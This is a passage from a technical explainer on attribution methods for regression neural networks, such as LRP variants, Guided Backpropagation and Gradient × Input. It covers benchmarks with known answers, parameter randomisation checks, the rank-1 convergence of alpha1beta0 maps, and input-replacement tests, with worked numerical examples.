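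The researchers also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first-layer biases so that its predictions stayed the same. The frames now consisted of zeros on a background of −1. The composite without the flat rule then gave no relevance to the interior of the frames and highlighted mostly their outlines. The version with the flat rule gave the same map as before, because that rule does not use the input values. A method can therefore rank first in a benchmark partly because the background pixels in the benchmark's images happen to be zero.

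### Finding the errors in a signal

Millan and Achard (2020), in *Explaining Regression Based Neural Network Model*, generated ideal signals, introduced errors at certain points, and trained a network to rate the quality of the damaged signals. The rating was based on the distance between the damaged signal and the ideal one. A good explanation of a low rating should therefore identify the time steps and signal dimensions that contain the errors.

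This resembles many practical uses of regression, such as scoring a movement or monitoring a machine, where the user wants to know what went wrong and when. It is also hard for any method that multiplies by the input. If the ideal signal is 1 at some moment and the damaged one is 0, LRP-0 and Gradient × Input must give that moment a score of zero despite the clear error. Measuring the signal as a difference from the ideal would solve this, but in practice the ideal signal may not be available.

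Millan and Achard found that existing methods gave noisy results, and they proposed AGRA ("accurate gradient"), which reduces the noise by training the network several times. It located the faulty time steps better than the methods they compared it with. Locating an error is easier than dividing a rating correctly among the inputs, so the result is not evidence about the size of the scores.

Combining maps from several training runs also changes what the explanation describes. If five networks give similar ratings but rely on slightly different cues, the combined map will tend to keep the cues they share and lose those specific to each network. This helps with finding errors in the signal, but is less useful for deciding whether to trust one particular network, because the cues specific to that network may be the problem.

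### Truth about the data and truth about the network

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computed. The benchmarks measure whether the explanation matches the equations or formula behind the data, which is the same thing only if the network has learned the right function, including how it depends on each input.

In the 2021 benchmark, the researchers also applied Gradient × Input to their linear regression, and the average correlation with the true attribution fell from about 0.8 to about 0.55. Gradient × Input is exact for a linear model, so the explanation was faithful to the model, and the correlation was low because the model itself was poor.

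The network's score of 0.8 probably has a similar cause. If the network had learned the formula exactly, occlusion would have recovered every contribution, because setting one input to zero removes only its own term from the sum. Integrated Gradients would have too, apart from rounding. Both would have had a correlation of 1, so the shortfall must come from differences between the network and the formula.

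LRP-0 would not have been exact even with a perfect network. Suppose a grid point adds 2 to the output for each degree up to 1 degree above normal, then subtracts 1 for each further degree. At 2 degrees above normal, its true contribution is 2 − 1 = 1. The slope there is −1, so Gradient × Input, and therefore LRP-0, gives 2 × (−1) = −2. With a perfect network, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients should therefore have differed on the benchmark. They tied with the actual network, which suggests that its errors are large enough to hide this weakness of LRP-0.

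A network with an R² of 99 percent can be so far off when its inputs are correlated. Suppose the true relation is 13x1 − 22x2, as in the example network while both hidden neurons are on, but the two inputs are almost always equal in the data. A network that computes −9x1 and ignores x2 will then make nearly the same predictions. If the inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.999, it explains 98.8 percent of the variance in the output. For the input (1, 1), LRP-0 correctly attributes this network's prediction of −9 entirely to x1. A benchmark would compare those scores, −9 and 0, with 13 and −22 and mark them as wrong. It would give a perfect score to a method that returned 13 and −22, even though the network does not perform that calculation.

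Large weather models show the same gap. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues, who calculated the exact derivatives of GraphCast, a neural network for global weather forecasting. The network overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared with a conventional weather model. The derivatives described the network accurately and revealed a fault in it. Finding such faults is one of the main reasons to explain a network.

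The benchmarks are still useful for comparing methods, because all the methods in a test explain the same network. When alpha1beta0 does much worse than LRP-0 on the same predictions, the network cannot be the reason. Small differences are less reliable, since a method might score slightly better by hiding the network's faults.

The Lorenz test can separate errors due to the network from errors due to the attribution rule. Gradient × Input and its physical reference differ only in whether the derivatives come from the network or from the equations, so any disagreement between them is due to the network. Gradient × Input and the LRP rules are compared on the same network, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.68 is due to the rule. Letzgus and colleagues' comparison with Shapley values also isolates the effect of the rule, because they calculated those values from the network being explained. These last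 two comparisons require choosing Gradient × Input or the Shapley value as the right standard, and that choice is easier to dispute than the formula behind an artificial dataset.

A benchmark could also narrow the gap by making the inputs independent, as Mamalakis and colleagues mention for their temperature maps. In the example above, a network that ignored x2 would then make large errors, so training would rule it out. The data would look less like real climate data, but the score would be a better measure of the explanation method.

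### The missing score for Guided Backpropagation

Published scores for Guided Backpropagation against a known regression attribution are hard to find. The Lorenz test and the two benchmarks by Mamalakis and colleagues do not include the method. *Explanation methods for regression tasks*, a bachelor's thesis by Boers, compares it with Integrated Gradients and a black-box method on regression models. Dobrescu and colleagues applied it to leaf counting, where the correct count is known but the correct contribution of each pixel is not.

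Guided Backpropagation is a kind of derivative, like the plain gradient, whose result was near zero. It would probably also do badly against true contributions, and the comparison would not be entirely fair. The derivatives from the tangent-linear model would be a better standard because they include negative effects, so the test would show how much Guided Backpropagation loses by discarding negative signals.

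A network with weights set by hand can serve as a first test, because it computes a known formula exactly. For example, y = 3 max(0, x1) − 2 max(0, x2) can be built with one hidden neuron for each input. Each input's true contribution relative to zero is its term in the formula.

| | Scores at (2, 1), where y = 4 | Scores at (1, 2), where y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 6, −2 | 3, −4 |
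| LRP-0 | 6, −2 | 3, −4 |
| LRP-0 at the output, then alpha1beta0 | 6, −2 | 3, −4 |
| Alpha1beta0 throughout | 4, 0 | −1, 0 |
| True derivatives | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation × input | 6, 0 | 3, 0 |

Guided Backpropagation gets x1 right by either standard but misses x2 completely, even at (1, 2), where x2 is the reason the prediction is negative. Passing this test doesn't prove that a method works, because the test is easy: no hidden neuron here combines two inputs. But a method that fails with two inputs and a known formula needs strong evidence from elsewhere before anyone relies on it for a network with thousands of inputs.

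## Checking whether a map depends on the network and predicts its behaviour

Tests with known answers need artificial data or exact equations, so they cannot show whether the explanation of a particular house price prediction is right. Two other checks work on any trained network. A user can reset part of the network to random weights and see whether the map changes, or replace inputs in order of their scores and measure how much the prediction changes.

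On image classifiers, resetting weights and replacing inputs lead to nearly opposite conclusions about alpha1beta0 and Guided Backpropagation, and researchers disagree about which to believe. For regression, resetting weights works best as a pass-or-fail check. Replacing inputs is more informative, as long as the user records the sign and unit of each change.

### Resetting the layers from the top

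Adebayo and colleagues proposed the parameter randomisation test in 2018. The user computes a map for the trained network, gives the last layer random weights, and computes the map again for the same input. The user then randomises the earlier layers as well, one at a time, moving towards the input. Random weights in the last layer are enough to make the predictions meaningless, so a map that stays the same did not depend on what that layer had learned.

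In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran this check on more methods, using 200 ImageNet photographs and two large classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM for alpha1beta0 and Guided Backpropagation stayed close to 1 even after they reset some of the convolutional layers. They also left the network intact and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The alpha1beta0 maps for the two classes were almost identical, while the methods that passed had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8.

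Guided Backpropagation maps are insensitive to the upper layers in particular. In the original study, the maps also stayed identical after the early layers were reset, but Sixt and colleagues found that a programming error had caused this.

In a regression network, resetting the last layer also changes the prediction, and with it the total that LRP divides up. The values in an alpha1beta0 map can therefore grow, shrink or change sign while their pattern stays the same. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw the sign change, so they also compared each map with its negative. A regression user should do the same and look at the pattern separately from the total.

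### Why alpha1beta0 keeps nearly the same pattern

Under alpha1beta0, the shares of relevance that a neuron passes down are never negative, and without biases they add up to 1. The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with one column for each upper neuron, and the backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by each layer's matrix in turn.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer. The matrix on the right belongs to the top layer, so the backward pass applies it first:

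$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.6\\0.7&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.5\\0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6\\0.8&0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.41&0.40\\0.59&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns of the product are almost equal, although the columns within each matrix are quite different. The next table shows how a relevance of 10 passes down through the layers, first from the first upper neuron and then from the second.

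| Layers passed | Starting from 10, 0 | Starting from 0, 10 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7, 3 | 4, 6 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 3.2, 6.8 | 4.4, 5.6 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 6.3, 3.7 | 6.8, 3.2 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 4.1, 5.9 | 4.0, 6.0 | 0.9996 |

After one layer, the two starting points still rank the neurons differently, but after four they give practically the same map. The lower layers continue to change the pattern, but the choice of starting point at the top hardly affects it.

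This happens because each column of a product is a weighted average of the columns of the matrices to its left. An average lies between the columns it averages, so the columns move closer together with every layer. In the limit, they are all multiples of one column, so the product has rank 1. Such a matrix turns any starting relevance into the same pattern, and only the pattern's scale and sign depend on the starting relevance.

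Sixt and colleagues proved this for products of non-negative matrices under mild conditions. The matrices must converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. The example network doesn't meet the last condition. At input A, x1 makes the only positive contribution to h1 and x2 the only one to h2, so the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two hidden neurons keep separate maps.

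Real dense layers have no such protection. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the same sizes as VGG-16's layers. The non-negative chains converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications. In convolutional layers, the patterns first merge locally, because each neuron passes relevance only to a small patch. Overlapping patches then spread the effect, though more slowly than in dense layers.

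### The cosine measure, and why DeepLIFT escapes

The cosine similarity in the table's last column compares the directions of two lists of scores, a and b:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of values have the same pattern, whatever the overall size of the values, and −1 if they have the same pattern with opposite signs. To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the real relevance values on an upper layer with random ones and propagated them down. They repeated this with other random values and compared the results at each layer. This check doesn't require retraining the network or resetting its weights, so a regression user can run it in a few minutes.

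Every method tested this way, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 at some layer. For alpha1beta0, the median came within a millionth of 1 even in a small classifier with four convolutional and two dense layers. Alpha2beta1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence on VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier.

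DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input chosen by the user. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but mixes them at every linear layer, where negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. This is the double negative from the example network, where x1 raises the output by lowering h2. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged like the other methods.

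With LRP-0, the columns of the product do not have to converge, because shares can be negative and a column is then no longer an average of earlier columns.

### What convergence would mean for a regression network

Sixt and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the consequences for regression are an inference from the mechanism. If an alpha1beta0 backward pass has fully converged and biases play no part, the score of input i is

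$$R_i = c_i \, y$$

where y is the starting relevance and the pattern c depends on the input and the lower layers but not on which output the user explains.

A network that predicts both tomorrow's temperature and rainfall could then return the same map for both, apart from scale. A forecaster might conclude that the same pressure system drives both forecasts, but the rule would have produced matching maps whether or not it did. Explaining −y would not help, because its map would have the same pattern.

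Convergence also makes the earlier remedy of using LRP-0 at the output and alpha1beta0 below less effective. Suppose LRP-0 gives the two top neurons in the matrix example relevances of 12 and −8. The values are 5.2 and −1.2 after one alpha1beta0 layer, and 0.3 and 3.7, both positive, after two. The signs that LRP-0 preserved at the top remain only if few alpha1beta0 layers follow, or if those layers keep different parts of the input separate.

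The tests on composites agree with this. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights changed the maps from a composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The finer details within each region stayed the same. The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, because that network averages over the whole image just before its only dense layer, so every location starts with the same relevance pattern. Many regression networks for images are ResNets with a new output layer, so they probably have the same weakness.

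A network with a single output has no second class to provide a map for comparison, so the user can attach a second output with random weights to the last hidden layer and compare the two outputs' maps. If the maps' cosine similarity is close to 1 or −1, the original map shows little about how the network combines its last hidden features into a prediction.

### The objection that the similarity score rewards noise

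Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change. Their first argument concerns the SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two corresponding patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the variances are equal, this factor is roughly the correlation between the patches. Two maps of random noise have a correlation near zero, so they get an almost perfect result on this check, although neither contains any information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why gradient methods do so well on it.

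Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are reset, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In a ResNet, skip connections carry much of the signal around a reset layer. When the researchers reset one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so similar maps were appropriate.

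Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the weights above both groups are random. By their formula, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more than the stronger group to a neuron that the stronger group activates.

These are good reasons not to treat the method whose map changes most as the best. Identical maps for different outputs of the same intact network still count against a method, because that comparison involves no random weights. Binder and colleagues themselves keep the randomisation check as a yes-or-no test of whether resetting the network changes the map at all.

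Their main evidence comes from a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how quickly the class score fell. It fell clearly faster with Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) show the same conflict within LRP in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. For each of 50 photographs, they explained VGG-16's two highest-ranked classes and compared how the two maps ranked the pixels, ignoring signs. On 200 other photographs, they blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels, once from the most relevant to the least and once in reverse. The perturbation score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better.

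| Rule | Rank correlation between the two classes | Perturbation score | Share of the output that the biases receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.76 | 0.053 | 92% |
| Alpha1beta0 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 16% |
| Alpha2beta1 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 32% |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | – |

The two AlphaBeta maps predict which patches matter, even though they barely depend on the class. Most of these photographs show one main object, and hiding it lowers the score of the correct class, so a map that marks the object does well even if it doesn't reflect how the network tells one class from another. Gibaru and Nyiri also note that maps that cover the object do better on this kind of test.

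LRP-0 did badly partly because its positive and negative scores largely cancel within a patch. A table of house features has no patches, so this result is weak evidence of how LRP-0 would perform on such data. The gap also depends on the architecture. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network without ReLUs, LRP-0 and a version of alpha1beta0 that conserves relevance both scored 0.216.

### Negative filtering and bounds on the scores

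The rank-1 proof covers alpha1beta0 but not Guided Backpropagation, which does more than multiply matrices. Zheng and colleagues argue that such maps align with the input, and their argument covers both rules. They call a backward rule "negative filtering" if it drops terms in a way that brings the signal closer to the layer's activations. Both rules do this by discarding negative signals or weights.

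Random weights do not stop this process, but deleting weights disrupts it. In one experiment, researchers kept only 0.25 percent of a dense layer's incoming neurons and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. This changed the maps much more than random weights did.

Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, which they take to imply that no change in the upper layers should affect the maps. But the proof excludes columns of zeros and columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the connections probably creates both. The experiment therefore shows that the maps depend on some properties of the upper layers, without refuting the proof.

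They have more direct evidence against the argument about large activations. In a trained VGG-16, they propagated only the largest 10 percent of a layer's activations, then only the smallest 10 percent of its positive activations. The two resulting maps resembled the input equally well when propagated from the higher layers, so large activations are not necessary for a stable map.

Binder and colleagues (2025, 2026) suggest another reason for the stability in their work on value bounds. The upper bound of 1 for alpha1beta0 holds however large the weights are, whereas the bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer. This explains why alpha1beta0 scores stay within a fixed range when the weights change, but not why their pattern stays the same, since the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within the bound.

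Their experiments show why the size of a map's scores and their pattern need to be treated separately. They averaged the maps for 25 noisy copies of an image, repeated this with 25 other copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, the typical distance was 447 times as large for the squared gradient as for alpha1beta0. After they scaled the averages to equal length, it was only 2.2 times as large, and alpha2beta1 had no advantage over the gradient. Most of the apparent stability of the AlphaBeta maps therefore came from their smaller scores.

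For someone using a regression network, the rank-1 proof is the most useful of these results because it traces the problem to the rule and leads to a quick check. The negative-filtering result extends the warning to Guided Backpropagation. The value bounds concern the size of the scores and don't guarantee that a map explains the right output.

### Replacing inputs and measuring the change

A perturbation test uses the network as it is. If an input has a large positive score, replacing it with a neutral value should lower the prediction. If it has a large negative score, replacing it should raise the prediction. Image studies usually measure only how quickly the correct class loses its score. A regression test has to keep both directions apart:

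1. Choose a replacement value for every input, and decide how many inputs, K, to replace.
2. Replace the inputs with positive scores one at a time, from the highest score down, and record the prediction after each step.
3. Restore the original input. Replace the inputs with negative scores, starting with the most negative, and record the predictions again.
4. Repeat both runs with K inputs in random order, and average over several such orders.
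5. Do this for many predictions, including low and negative ones.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after k replacements, the average effect of the positive run is

$$D^+ = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

For the negative run, the two terms in the brackets swap places. Both results are in the unit the network predicts, such as euros or degrees, and should be clearly larger than for the random orders. The user should leave out the absolute value signs, because with them a large change in the wrong direction would count as a success.

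The example network at B = (1, 1) shows what can be learned from the signs. It predicts −9 there, and the replacement value is zero.

| Input replaced | Change in the prediction | LRP-0 | Alpha1beta0 | Alpha2beta1 | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −7 | 13 | −9 | −45 | 9 |
| x2 | +18 | −22 | 0 | 36 | −6 |

A correct score has the opposite sign to the change in the prediction. LRP-0 and Guided Backpropagation pass this test for both inputs, but the AlphaBeta rule fails when the prediction is negative because it reverses the sign of the scores.

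Positive and negative scores need separate runs because opposite effects can cancel. At A = (2, 1), replacing both inputs lowers the prediction by only 4, although replacing either one alone has a much larger effect. A method that produces no negative scores cannot complete the negative run. The user should report this as missing information and not just compare the positive runs.

The size of the change is harder to interpret than its sign. Replacing an input can switch off hidden neurons, as it does for x1 at A, so a difference between the score and the change does not prove the score wrong. But if the scores are typically ten times as large as the changes, they are not reliable as amounts of money or energy.

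### Which value to put in place

The replacement value should match the reference value that the scores are relative to. For LRP-0 on standardised inputs, this is each input's average. In the linear price model, the floor area's score of 200,000 euros is relative to an area of zero, so the score would look five times too large if the user replaced the area with its average.

In their 2022 tests on images, Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because blurring removes texture but roughly preserves colour. Blurring works less well if the output depends on averages. A network that estimates a region's mean temperature from a weather map would hardly react, because blurring barely changes regional averages, so even the most important area would appear irrelevant. Substituting values from another day would be a better test.

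Replacement can also create inputs that never occur. Suppose a user changes the floor area of a ten-room house from 300 square metres to 80 and leaves the other inputs the same. The network was not trained on any ten-room houses that small, so its new prediction may reflect poor extrapolation more than the importance of floor area. Higgs and colleagues list correlated inputs and inputs outside the normal range of the data among the most important difficulties in regression.

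Binder and colleagues accept this objection to their own perturbation test, and add that different replacements give different results. They defend the test on the grounds that it examines the trained network on slightly implausible data, whereas randomisation examines an implausible network that nobody would use. This is a fair reason to prefer perturbation, but only if the changes are small. After 30 replacements, an input may no longer resemble anything in the training data.

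One alternative is to remove the highest-scoring inputs and retrain the network on the altered data, so that it is no longer unfamiliar with them. Sixt and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both did worse than a random ordering of the inputs in such a test by Hooker and colleagues. But retraining produces a different network, which may find the same information in the remaining inputs. The test is therefore better evidence about the information in the data than about what the original network used.

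For photographs, Zheng and colleagues fed the map itself into the network. This cannot be done with a table of house features, because a score in euros is not a valid floor area or year of construction.

For tabular regression, it is more practical to replace related inputs together, such as floor area and number of rooms, and compare the change in the prediction with the sum of their scores. The new values can come from several real examples that are otherwise similar to the original. If the prediction rises with some of these examples and falls with others, the test cannot show whether the summed score has the right sign.

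### Symptoms and likely causes

Some faults are visible before running any of these tests. Gradient × Input is a useful comparison for several of these faults because it doesn't require choosing a propagation rule.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The total does not equal the prediction | Biases received a share. A large ε absorbed relevance. Some neurons had no contributions of the sign that the rule needs, which cost alpha1beta0 a median of 45 percent of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The backward pass started from 1, or from the sum before a final softplus. The method is Guided Backpropagation, whose scores have no fixed total. | Add the relevance of the biases to the total. Divide ε by ten. Compare the totals layer by layer to find where they change. |
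| All scores have one sign | Alpha1beta0 in every layer, or in many layers below a signed output rule. A flat or bounded-input rule in the first layer. The inputs may also really all push in the same direction. | Compute Gradient × Input. Replace a few inputs and see whether the prediction moves both ways. |
| The map is blank | Guided Backpropagation on a network whose active neurons all lower the output. A prediction of exactly zero under LRP-epsilon. A division of zero by zero that the software turned into zeros. Inputs that are all at their standardised average. Hidden neurons that are all off, so that only biases determine the prediction. | Look at the prediction, the hidden activations and the signs of the output weights. Explain −f, or assign the contributions to the last hidden layer directly. |
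| Different outputs have identical maps | Convergence under alpha1beta0 or alpha2beta1. Guided Backpropagation in a wide network. A program that explains the same output each time. Outputs that really depend on the same inputs, such as the mean and the maximum temperature. | Compute Gradient × Input for both outputs. If those maps differ, the rule or the program is at fault. If they match, the network probably treats the outputs alike. |
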